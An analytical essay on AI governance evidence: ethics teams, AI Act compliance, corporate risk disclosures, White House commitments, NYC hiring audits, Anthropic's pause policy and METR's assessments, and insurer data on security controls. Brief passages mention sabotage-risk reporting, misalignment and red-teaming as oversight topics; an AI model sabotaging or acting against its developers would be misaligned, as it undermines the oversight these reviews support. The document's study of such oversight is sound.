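Staff in early AI ethics programs depended on persuasion too. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues attended about 40 hours of industry events in 2022 and interviewed 25 people for 30 to 70 minutes each. Most were current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The companies had from about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees.

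Few colleagues openly opposed the ethics workers, but the workers usually couldn't require changes, so they learned to persuade people to make them. One, whom Ali and colleagues call Kate, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. Another, Dave, asked around to learn who had the most influence on a team before he presented results to it. Persuasion sometimes worked, which is why Ali and colleagues reject the simple claim that ethics programs are only for show. But the results depended on who was involved, so the same ethics team could improve one product and have no effect on the next.

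Many interviewees said that their main problem was a lack of support from company leaders. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would back the team when it got in the way of a product launch. Such clashes were more likely because product teams often asked for advice after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when any serious change meant a delay. Several people recalled cases in which the right answer was not to use AI for the feature at all. That advice is much easier to give at the design stage, and the interviewees reported better experiences when teams came to them early.

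Companies also rewarded what they could count, such as revenue and the number of monthly users. An intern called James worked at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team had to prove that the company would lose more by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw strong enough evidence. Frequent reorganizations, which gave James three bosses in three months, made persuasion harder because they broke up the relationships it relied on.

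People who raised a problem could put themselves at risk. Dave had started the ethics program at one company, but he left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch, with no protection if they resented it. Several interviewees said that people from marginalized groups felt this pressure more. They mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google had made headlines.

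A director outside the ethics team said in an interview that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team, and that fairness problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms, so readers can compare his account with what outsiders found.

Most of the other accounts have no such check. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, but those who could not talk may have had worse stories. The interviewees also judged their own advice, and nobody established whether the changes that teams refused would have prevented harm. In a survey that Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of the algorithm auditors who responded said they had made recommendations that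 were not carried out. This gives some support from another group, but an auditor could say this after a single refusal.

These interviews cover a period before the European Union's AI Act and before frontier developers published safety frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic were too small at the time to be included in the sample. Some safety staff now have a formal role in release decisions, so they should depend less on charm. Staff have still resigned over safety policy since then, so a formal process has not ended these disputes.

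Newer fieldwork also suggests that principles and practice may be less separate than the interviews imply. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) discusses a 2025 study in which Lorenn Ruster and Jenny Davis worked with three AI startups. Ruster and Davis argue that principles and practice develop together, each continually affecting the other.

### How engineers ranked the AI Act

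Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos went on to study what engineers do when asked to help with compliance. Their site was an AI startup that makes training and support tools for industry and has about ten people in development and related roles. Its products fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case future products fell within it.

In November 2025, three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes on 14 requirements drawn from the Act. Small groups wrote down what the company already did about each and what else it could do. The whole team then discussed each item until they agreed where to place it on a chart of impact and effort.

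| Requirements | Impact | Effort | What lay behind the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and human oversight, such as telling users that they are dealing with AI | High | Low | The product already did much of this |
| Performance evaluation, such as logging and accuracy tests | High | High | Developers wanted the same tools to find faults |
| Technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management | Low | High | Developers saw paperwork for auditors, or could not tell what the law required |

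A legal duty can match what engineers want, as it did with logging. The Act requires automatic records of events that could reveal a risk. The developers already wanted such records because customers' descriptions of errors were often incomplete. The company installed one system for both purposes. An engineer said, "Now we can trace exactly what happened."

The company held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but before the workshop its AI governance existed mainly in the governance officer's head and in documents that colleagues rarely used. The workshop produced a list of tasks, one of which was to tell the team about the risk management that the certificate covers. An auditor could truthfully confirm that the company had a system for managing AI even though the people who built the product took little part in it.

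Learning a rule's purpose changed some attitudes. One participant had not realized how much the team had "in common with the law", and another had begun to see governance as less of a "necessary evil". But seven of the eight still agreed afterward that governance competed with product quality for time and resources, and developers called the benefit of technical documentation beyond compliance "negligible". The workshop seems to have shown engineers which goals they already shared with the law, but there is little sign that it persuaded them to value the law's other goals. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos suggest presenting documentation as a way to understand and improve a system, but they have not tested this.

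Even the favorable comments deserve somewhat less weight, because people may be polite about a colleague's workshop. Jarvers was both the lead researcher and the company's AI governance officer, and with eight respondents the survey could not be fully anonymous. An outside researcher helped run the workshop and took separate notes, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The study followed the work for eight weeks and describes three of the resulting changes in detail, but it did not measure whether the product became safer.

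The low ratings also combine several complaints. The team builds on other companies' models rather than training its own, so it struggled to see how the data rules applied. It was also waiting for a simplified documentation form that the Act promises to small companies, which had not appeared 18 months after the Act became law. Clearer guidance could address both problems without changing anyone's view of documentation.

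The engineers may have been the wrong people to ask about documentation. Eight people who built a system together remember how it works, but a new employee needs a written description, and so does a customer trying to work out why the system has started giving dangerous advice. Suppose a good technical description takes 60 hours a year to maintain and saves the developers only 10. If it also saves each of 20 customers 5 hours a year, it saves 110 hours in all, nearly twice the time spent maintaining it.

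The same goes for formal risk management. Developers find many faults while testing and debugging, but mostly ones that show up in ordinary use. A written review can prompt someone to ask about a failure the team has never seen.

The journey form and the technical description both feel pointless to the people who fill them in, so it is difficult to separate clutter from useful records by asking them. It is more useful to ask who would use each document and when. Nobody needed the form once the trackers were running, but an incident investigator might need the description once, years after the engineers who wrote it had left.

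## Published commitments compared with company conduct

Someone inside a company can ask who uses a document and when, while outsiders mostly have to work with what the company publishes. But outsiders can read documents from far more companies than a researcher could visit. Some have counted the risks that hundreds of companies mention. Others have looked for evidence that companies kept particular promises.

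### Which risks the largest companies mention

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. They gathered 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and used a language model to mark the passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. People then checked the results. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognized that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

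Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 also acknowledged none (95% confidence interval: 54% to 70%). The top 100 mentioned discrimination most often (41%), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35%) and fraud and scams (29%).

A separate panel of 272 experts judged how severe the harm from each risk was likely to be by 2030, and their judgments bore little relation to what companies mentioned. Four of the top 100 companies acknowledged that AI could develop dangerous capabilities. None acknowledged the concentration of power or a race that puts speed ahead of safety, although the experts placed all three among the five most severe risks. Companies paid more attention to risks to which the experts thought their sector was vulnerable. But even when the experts called a sector extremely vulnerable to a risk, companies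 in that sector failed to mention it 77% of the time.

The pattern makes sense if companies write mainly about their own losses. A bank loses money to fraud and can face lawsuits over discrimination, whereas the harm from a reckless race to develop AI would fall mostly on other people. Some omissions are also reasonable, since a supermarket chain, for example, can do little about the concentration of power.

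That excuse doesn't apply to companies that build general-purpose AI. Of the 13 in the top 100, 11 (85%) acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, in which AI systems act against the goals of their designers or users. However, the sample, which Saeri and colleagues drew in December 2025, left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed at the time. Both have published a good deal about misalignment, so the 15% figure is more representative of large listed technology companies than of frontier developers.

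Saeri and colleagues also found that 71 of the top 100 companies reported at least one mitigation, while 68 acknowledged a risk. At least three companies therefore reported a mitigation without naming any of the 24 risks. Companies that mentioned both rarely linked them. For example, a reader usually can't tell which risk a company's AI council is meant to reduce.

### Telling substance from boilerplate

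Counting mentions treats a vague sentence and a detailed plan alike. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) tries to separate them in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in the United Kingdom. It uses a language model to find passages about AI risk and grade each on a three-level scale. The last column of the table covers the 643 reports from 2025 that mentioned AI as a risk.

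| Grade | Test | Example | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | The passage could appear unchanged in any company's report | AI is changing quickly and may affect the business | 11% |
| Moderate | It names a specific area but gives no mechanism or remedy in detail | AI regulation may affect the company's compliance duties | 79% |
| Substantive | It describes a specific mechanism and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets | The company has set aside £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a given date | 10% |

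Between 2020 and 2025, the share of all reports that mentioned AI risk rose from 2.8% to 41.2%, while the share with substantive disclosure rose only from 0.3% to 4.3%. This gap has widened every year, as Jaworski and Sutton stress, mainly because far more companies now mention the subject. Among reports that mention AI risk, the share with substantive disclosure has stayed at about 10% since 2023, so companies have not become vaguer.

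The 4.3% probably understates how many reports contain something concrete. Each report received the most common grade among its passages, so a report with one substantive paragraph and three moderate ones would count as moderate. Jaworski and Sutton also treat the grades as approximate, because the line between moderate and substantive is subjective.

The test measures detail, not safety. Investors can learn from the £5 million figure in the example what the company is spending to comply with a law, but not whether the spending will make anyone safer. A company could score well by describing an expensive control that doesn't work.

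An annual report may be vague about AI because the company has not worked out how to manage the risk, or because its lawyers worry that a specific statement will be used against it. Annual reports may also be a poor place to look for detail, since companies write them for shareholders. A new provision of the UK's corporate governance code may help to separate these explanations. For financial years starting in 2026, boards that follow the code must declare whether their most important internal controls worked. If a board can make that declaration but its report stays vague about AI, it is less convincing that the company has not yet worked out how to manage the risk.

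### Promises to the White House

A promise gives researchers something more definite to check than a risk disclosure does. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and reporting what models can and can't do.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

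The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), and Apple scored lowest (13%). Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which also helps promote the models. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, which required evidence that the teams had adequate resources or real authority.

The companies scored highest on watermarking, the labeling of AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, so they could pass without doing anything. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the companies' average on any other commitment.

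A low score is also ambiguous, because Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence. Apart from their commitment to public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof. Wang and colleagues counted only what the companies themselves published, partly for fairness, since each company could then control its score by deciding what to disclose. A company can therefore raise its score by writing more about what it already does.

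### Red-teaming since 2024

The first White House commitment was to red-team models. In a 2024 review, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Michael Feffer and colleagues examined recent exercises in the industry and the research literature and found little agreement on what the term meant. Exercises differed in what they tested, who did the testing and what happened to the results, and their purpose was often vague. Feffer and colleagues thought red-teaming could be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk verged on security theater. The scores from the end of that year fit this criticism, since only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming that covered all the dangers the commitment listed.

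Leading developers have since become more specific. In February 2026, Anthropic set a target for its automated red-teaming to surpass the combined contributions of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty. OpenAI has invited outside organizations to examine its safeguards from within. However, Anthropic itself decided that it had met its target, and the 2024 criticism still applies to any company that reports only that it has "red-teamed" a product.

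### New York City's audit law

Unlike the White House commitments, New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, carries penalties. It covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. Each year, they must have an independent auditor compare how the tool treats applicants of different races and sexes. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

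The main result is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can comply even if the ratio it publishes is very low.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Employers that posted neither had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers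 its tool, and outsiders cannot see how it makes hiring decisions. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that they cannot tell how many of the employers without postings broke the law.

The law also gives employers with bad results a reason to hide them. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit could help the people suing. Nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8, which may be because the tools are fair or because employers with worse numbers kept them private.

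Even a published ratio can mislead. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analyzed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and identified missing data as a serious weakness. Suppose an audit covers 100 men, of whom 50 advance, and 100 women, of whom 45 advance. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9, which looks acceptable. But another 50 applicants did not give their sex, and the tool advanced only 10 of them. If all 50 were women, the true ratio would be (55 ÷ 150) ÷ 0.50, or 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could fall below 0.8 after accounting for missing data. Some employers and auditors also replaced each old audit with the new one, which makes earlier audits difficult to check.

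New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025, the New York state comptroller published an audit of the department's work, which the law firm DLA Piper summarized in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, so the difference came from how carefully each group read them.

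The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. A small number of complaints therefore didn't show that employers were obeying the law. The department also had a workbook for deciding whether a company had broken the law but did not use it, which is an example of policy-practice decoupling at the regulator.

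The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their automated hiring tools where appropriate. It has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Watching these demonstrations should help more than having extra staff read websites, because the department could then see whether an employer that published no audit needed one.

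### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Frontier developers wrote their own rules, so they can change them. Anthropic's original safety framework, from September 2023, stated that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause in version 3.0.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It had expected clear thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

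Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, and the research organization RAND had described its highest level of protection for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it alone stopped, less careful companies could take the lead.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes another flaw in the old policy. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it could be obliged to pay for very expensive safeguards or to pause. This gave the company a reason not to declare it, so a strict promise could make its own account of the danger less reliable.

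Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, at first thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise to pause would have damaged its reputation. They also thought an actual pause would have been a believable warning because of the sacrifice it required. Anthropic can now report that the risk is too high and continue anyway, which they expected to attract much less attention. They worried that other developers, which had modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, might use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

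The promise was never as firm as many people believed. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second widened this exception in a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund criticize the company for not correcting the impression that the commitment was binding.

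They nonetheless came to view the new version more favorably. It kept the existing safeguards and added regular Risk Reports that also cover some models used only inside the company. They would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it would not follow. However, they note that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so dropping the pause commitment affected what it might do with future models. A reader comparing its conduct in January and March 2026 might have found no difference. The commitment would have mattered only when a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards, and Anthropic had dropped it by then. Developers can stop without such a promise, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it shelved a release after safety tests.

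Version 3.0 also changed the thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new version dropped this requirement and kept a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. If a model reaches that threshold, Anthropic promises to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap, but it does not treat those goals as hard commitments.

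On November 10, 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its overall pace and what it expected of future models, not what it had observed in current ones. The early declaration supports the argument that a company will be more candid about a threshold when crossing it has milder consequences. But outside evaluators had published an assessment of Anthropic five days earlier, so the company may also have found it harder to stay silent.

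### What METR saw from inside

Public ratings of AI developers, such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, let outsiders compare companies and can embarrass the secretive ones. The index rates developers every year on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building their models, the models themselves and their use. But Wang and colleagues point out that all such ratings are limited by the lack of information about what happens inside the companies. The White House scores have the same weakness.

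The evaluation organization METR has had more access. In March 2026, it published a review of the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR concluded that the February section on automated research in Anthropic's risk reporting did not adequately support its conclusion. The section cited a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the models, but METR thought it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. The section also relied substantially on non-public evidence, so ordinary readers had little chance of checking it.

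METR then carried out a longer assessment from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the assessment. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

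Inside access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

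The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to 2 and how unsure the company was. Someone rating the public report could have credited Anthropic for disclosing its position on the speed-up, with no way to notice the omission.

Evaluators with inside access can't always publish the evidence they see. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion.

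The public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR has given some reason for that trust by publishing criticism of the company in May and November, even though it depends on Anthropic for access.

### When secrecy is a safeguard

Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing this information would add to the danger. But the information is also worth a lot of money to competitors, and an outsider cannot tell whether a particular redaction protects the public or the company's lead.

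Companies have a stronger case for secrecy about how they protect model weights, because details of who can access the files and which alarms protect them would help a thief. This makes the lowest scores in the White House study harder to interpret. The 16 companies averaged only 17% for protecting weights, and 11 scored zero. Some of those 11 mostly do not develop models and may have had few weights to protect. (Wang and colleagues also give the average as 22.9%, but only 17% matches the scores they report for individual companies.)

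Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about security could undermine it, but each of the three weight-security measures they looked for appeared in at least one company's public documents. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had a program to detect threats from insiders. A company can reveal that much without explaining how to evade the program.

A company's silence about a safety measure is stronger evidence that it lacks the measure if companies that have it usually say so. Suppose half of all developers have an insider-threat program, and one in five of those mentions it publicly. A developer that doesn't mention one still has a 44% chance of having one, so its silence is very weak evidence that it has none. Now suppose half of developers pay bounties to people who report flaws, and 95% of those advertise the bounties. A developer that doesn't advertise bounties has only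 about a 5% chance of paying them.

On this reasoning, the scores for bounties are more troubling than those for weights, even though the bounty scores were higher. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero for bounties, and a company gains little from keeping a bounty secret, because people who haven't heard of it won't send in reports.

Regulators can sometimes get information that would be unsafe to publish. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency in reports that are not public. According to Saeri and colleagues, large companies in most places have no such channel for AI, apart from existing rules such as those on cybersecurity. They also note that a company can acknowledge a weakness without describing its defenses, so secrecy does not explain why so many large companies mention no AI risks.

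Silence about accidents is even harder to interpret. Of the 9,821 annual reports they studied, Jaworski and Sutton found only four that described harm an AI system had caused. British companies have almost certainly had more than four such incidents, but they have little reason to tell shareholders about minor failures, and disclosure could invite lawsuits.

A company can also earn credit for a real action that leaves the main problem in place. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, even though, as they note, the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The partnerships may well help some children, but finding out whether children are safer overall would require measuring the abuse itself, which the encryption makes harder.

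## Statistical studies of which controls go with fewer incidents

Insurers ask applicants which security measures they use. They also learn about incidents that companies rarely disclose to shareholders, because companies report them to claim payouts. By matching the two records, an insurer can see whether companies with a given control go on to have fewer incidents.

Nearly all of these records concern ordinary computer security incidents, such as fraud, data theft and ransomware. Cybersecurity is still a useful comparison for AI safety because it too has attackers who adapt, a large market in products and certificates, and companies that keep their failures quiet. Evidence from factories, hospitals and personnel departments also helps test whether visible structures do any good.

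### Eighteen studies of computer security

No authority ranks security controls by how well they work, so Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, tried to assemble a ranking from existing research. They accepted a study only if its data came from real systems facing real attackers, it examined security controls, procedures or technologies, and its outcome mattered to the whole organization, as an insurance claim does but an antivirus program's success at recognizing a particular virus does not. Eighteen studies met these criteria, 11 from industry and seven from universities, and together they reported 128 statistical results.

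Requiring data on real attackers excludes some impressive results. One earlier analysis tested Cyber Essentials, the British government's basic security scheme, on four imaginary companies and 200 randomly chosen software flaws. The scheme's controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137 flaws that affected the companies. But the analysis assumed that companies install security updates promptly. It also chose flaws at random, which attackers don't do, and only about 5% of flaws are ever exploited.

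The 18 studies measured different things in different ways, so Woods and Seymour could not average the results. They looked instead for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top, and found two. The first is reducing the attack surface (the parts of a network an attacker can reach) by closing unused connections and locking down weak default settings. The second is patching, or installing updates that fix known flaws, quickly. In one insurer's data, companies running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to file a claim.

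A company's attack surface depends partly on its size. Among companies that host websites, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in how much criminals abused their networks. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A large company can therefore have more incidents than a small one even if it is more careful, so a raw count of incidents is a poor way to compare their safety programs.

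The top two controls both require continuing work rather than a one-time purchase that a company can display, and outsiders notice that work mainly when it stops. Woods and Seymour conclude that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has one. Businesses with products to sell supplied much of the evidence, so Woods and Seymour are somewhat reassured that the result favors tedious work over purchases. They compare it to the healthcare industry publishing studies that recommend fresh air and exercise.

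Indiana University's Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research (CACR) also searched for systematic studies. According to its *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, it rejected many sources, including government ones, that did not publish their methods. It counted how often each control appeared in the three that remained and produced a list of 12. Like Woods and Seymour's ranking, the list includes secure settings, but it omits prompt patching. Three of its entries are for multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Locking down settings is the safest recommendation because it appears in both lists.

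### How to read a ratio of 5.58

The most quotable numbers in the review come from Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, which the insurance broker published in 2023. Marsh McLennan matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of claims and incident notices, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control it calculated:

signal strength = probability of an incident without the control ÷ probability with it

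A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control had incidents twice as often. MFA had the lowest ratio, 1.44, of the 11 controls that Woods and Seymour compare. The table shows four of the others.

| Control | What the company said it did | Ratio | Companies with it | Fall in all incidents if every company had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | Used tools that enforce secure settings and restore them | 5.58 | 96% | 15% |
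| Privileged access management | Managed administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% | 56% |
| Fast patching | Aimed to fix high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% | 47% |
| Training | Sent staff mock phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% | 8% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it, on the generous assumption that each control causes the whole difference in risk. If a hardened company has 1 unit of risk, the average company has 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 5.58, or 1.18 units. Hardening the remaining 4% would cut the average to 1, a fall of 15%. On the same assumption, getting every company to patch within a week would prevent about three times as many incidents, even though its ratio is less than half as large. The last column is therefore more useful than the ratios to a regulator deciding which controls to encourage, though the 5.58 is the relevant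 figure for a company without hardening.

The 5.58 ratio is also fragile because so few companies lacked hardening. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 companies, only 40 would lack it. If 2% of the others had an incident, a ratio of 5.58 would mean four or five incidents among those 40, and two fewer would lower the ratio to about 3.

A bigger problem is confounding, in which a third factor affects both the control and the outcome. Suppose 500 companies are well run and have a 1% chance of an incident each year, while 500 are badly run and have a 4% chance. A control that has no effect, such as a framed security policy in the lobby, could still appear to reduce incidents. If 90% of the well-run companies and 30% of the badly run ones have the framed policy, the incident rate is 1.75% among companies with it and 3.63% among those without. The second rate is 2.07 times the first, a higher ratio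 than Marsh McLennan's figures for training and MFA.

There are signs of this in the real data. Companies that aimed to fix critical flaws within a week had a ratio of 1.57, compared with 2.19 for those that aimed to fix the less dangerous high-severity flaws that quickly. Fixing less dangerous flaws is unlikely to protect a company more, so the 24% of companies that set the harder target of fixing high-severity flaws within a week were probably better run in general. Another study in the review found that 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it, even though MFA cannot restore files.

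Marsh McLennan considered each control separately and warned readers not to multiply the ratios, because companies tend to adopt controls together. Multiplying the five largest ratios would imply that a company with all five controls is about 174 times safer than one with none.

Confounding can also hide a benefit. Woods and Seymour point out that financial companies suffer many attacks despite investing in the best controls, because criminals go where the money is. They still think correlations are worth acting on when technical knowledge supports them. It supports a correlation between patching and fewer incidents, since an attacker cannot exploit a flaw the company has already fixed, but it doesn't support one for displaying a framed certificate in the lobby.

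### Why multi-factor authentication comes first and last

Microsoft researchers found that MFA reduced the risk of account takeover by 99%. A similar study of Google accounts found that device-based MFA stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. These results seem to conflict with MFA ranking last among controls when organizations are compared.

Part of the answer is that an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, each with a 1% chance of takeover in a year, and MFA cuts that to 0.01%. If every account has MFA, the chance of at least one takeover is about 10%. If 50 accounts lack it, the chance is 45%. In either case, the company could truthfully tell an insurer that it uses MFA. Marsh McLennan's results fit this explanation. Its three questions about particular uses of MFA had ratios of 1.25, 0.85 and 0.84, and only companies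 that answered yes to all three reached 1.44.

Attackers can also avoid the login. According to Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026), the insurer Coalition traced 38% of its customers' ransomware incidents in 2025 to software flaws and 27% to stolen credentials. If MFA stopped 99% of the credential attacks and none of the rest, incidents would fall by 27%, a ratio of about 1.4. The close match with Marsh McLennan's result is partly luck, since the dates and companies differ, but the arithmetic shows that a control that stops nearly all attacks of one kind can have a modest effect on total incidents.

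Woods and Seymour add that Marsh McLennan's clients may be larger companies facing more capable attackers, and that its method is prone to spurious results. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that between 90% and 100% of the companies in Marsh McLennan's newer data had MFA, which leaves few companies without it for comparison. In Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), companies whose MFA resists phishing were 9% less likely to have a breach than companies with weaker kinds.

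In the same release, each additional 25% of staff computers with endpoint detection, software that watches a machine for signs of attack, was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. A company that covers every computer would have a risk about 27% lower than one that covers a quarter of them, though both would answer yes if asked whether they have the product. Hardening still ranked first in 2025, and incident-response planning, which includes rehearsals, ranked fifth.

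### Products and the insurers that sell them

Woods and Seymour found the least evidence to support telling companies to buy particular security products. Few studies could compare classes of product, let alone brands. Woods and Seymour contrast this with Covid vaccines, where governments could compare one that cut risk by 97% with one that cut it by 91%.

Insurers' newer data show that rankings of brands go out of date, which is another reason for caution. Studies from 2023 linked higher risk to Fortinet and Pulse Secure VPNs, which let staff connect to the company's network from elsewhere. At-Bay's *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025) reported that companies using Cisco or Citrix VPNs in 2024 were nearly seven times as likely to suffer ransomware as companies with no VPN the insurer could detect. The following year, a gang called Akira targeted SonicWall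 devices, which were then involved in 55% of the ransomware attacks that came through remote access. Among email services, Google's business customers had half the claims rate of Microsoft's in a 2023 study, but the rate for Google's customers more than tripled during 2024.

The general advice to reduce the attack surface has held up better. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* traced 73% of ransomware attacks with a known entry point to VPNs, up from 38% in 2023. In Coalition's data, companies whose VPN login page was open to the internet were three to four times as likely to have an incident, and those with exposed remote-desktop software were three to eight times as likely to file a claim. Companies that leave these services exposed probably neglect other security measures too, so the exposure itself may not explain the whole difference.

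At-Bay also reports that 60% of Akira's victims had leading endpoint tools. Judging whether the tools helped requires knowing how many of all customers had them. If 60% did, the tools made no difference, but if 90% did, companies without them were six times as likely to become victims, and the tools were very effective.

The insurer credits a different service, round-the-clock monitoring of a company's network by human experts. Every Akira victim that escaped encryption had such monitoring, and none of At-Bay's own monitoring customers filed an Akira claim. This explanation is plausible because two-thirds of the attacks came at night or on weekends, when nobody else was watching. But At-Bay sells the service, and the finding about survivors doesn't show how many monitored companies the gang encrypted anyway. Companies that pay for monitoring may also have fewer old VPN devices.

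In Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*, Adam Tyra, At-Bay's security chief for customers, gave advice that was less useful for selling it. He said companies can get "almost the same level of protection" from an effective endpoint tool if they let it block attacks automatically and watch its alerts. Many companies own such a tool but aren't comfortable with automatic blocking. Without the blocking, they still have the tool and most of the expense, but much less protection.

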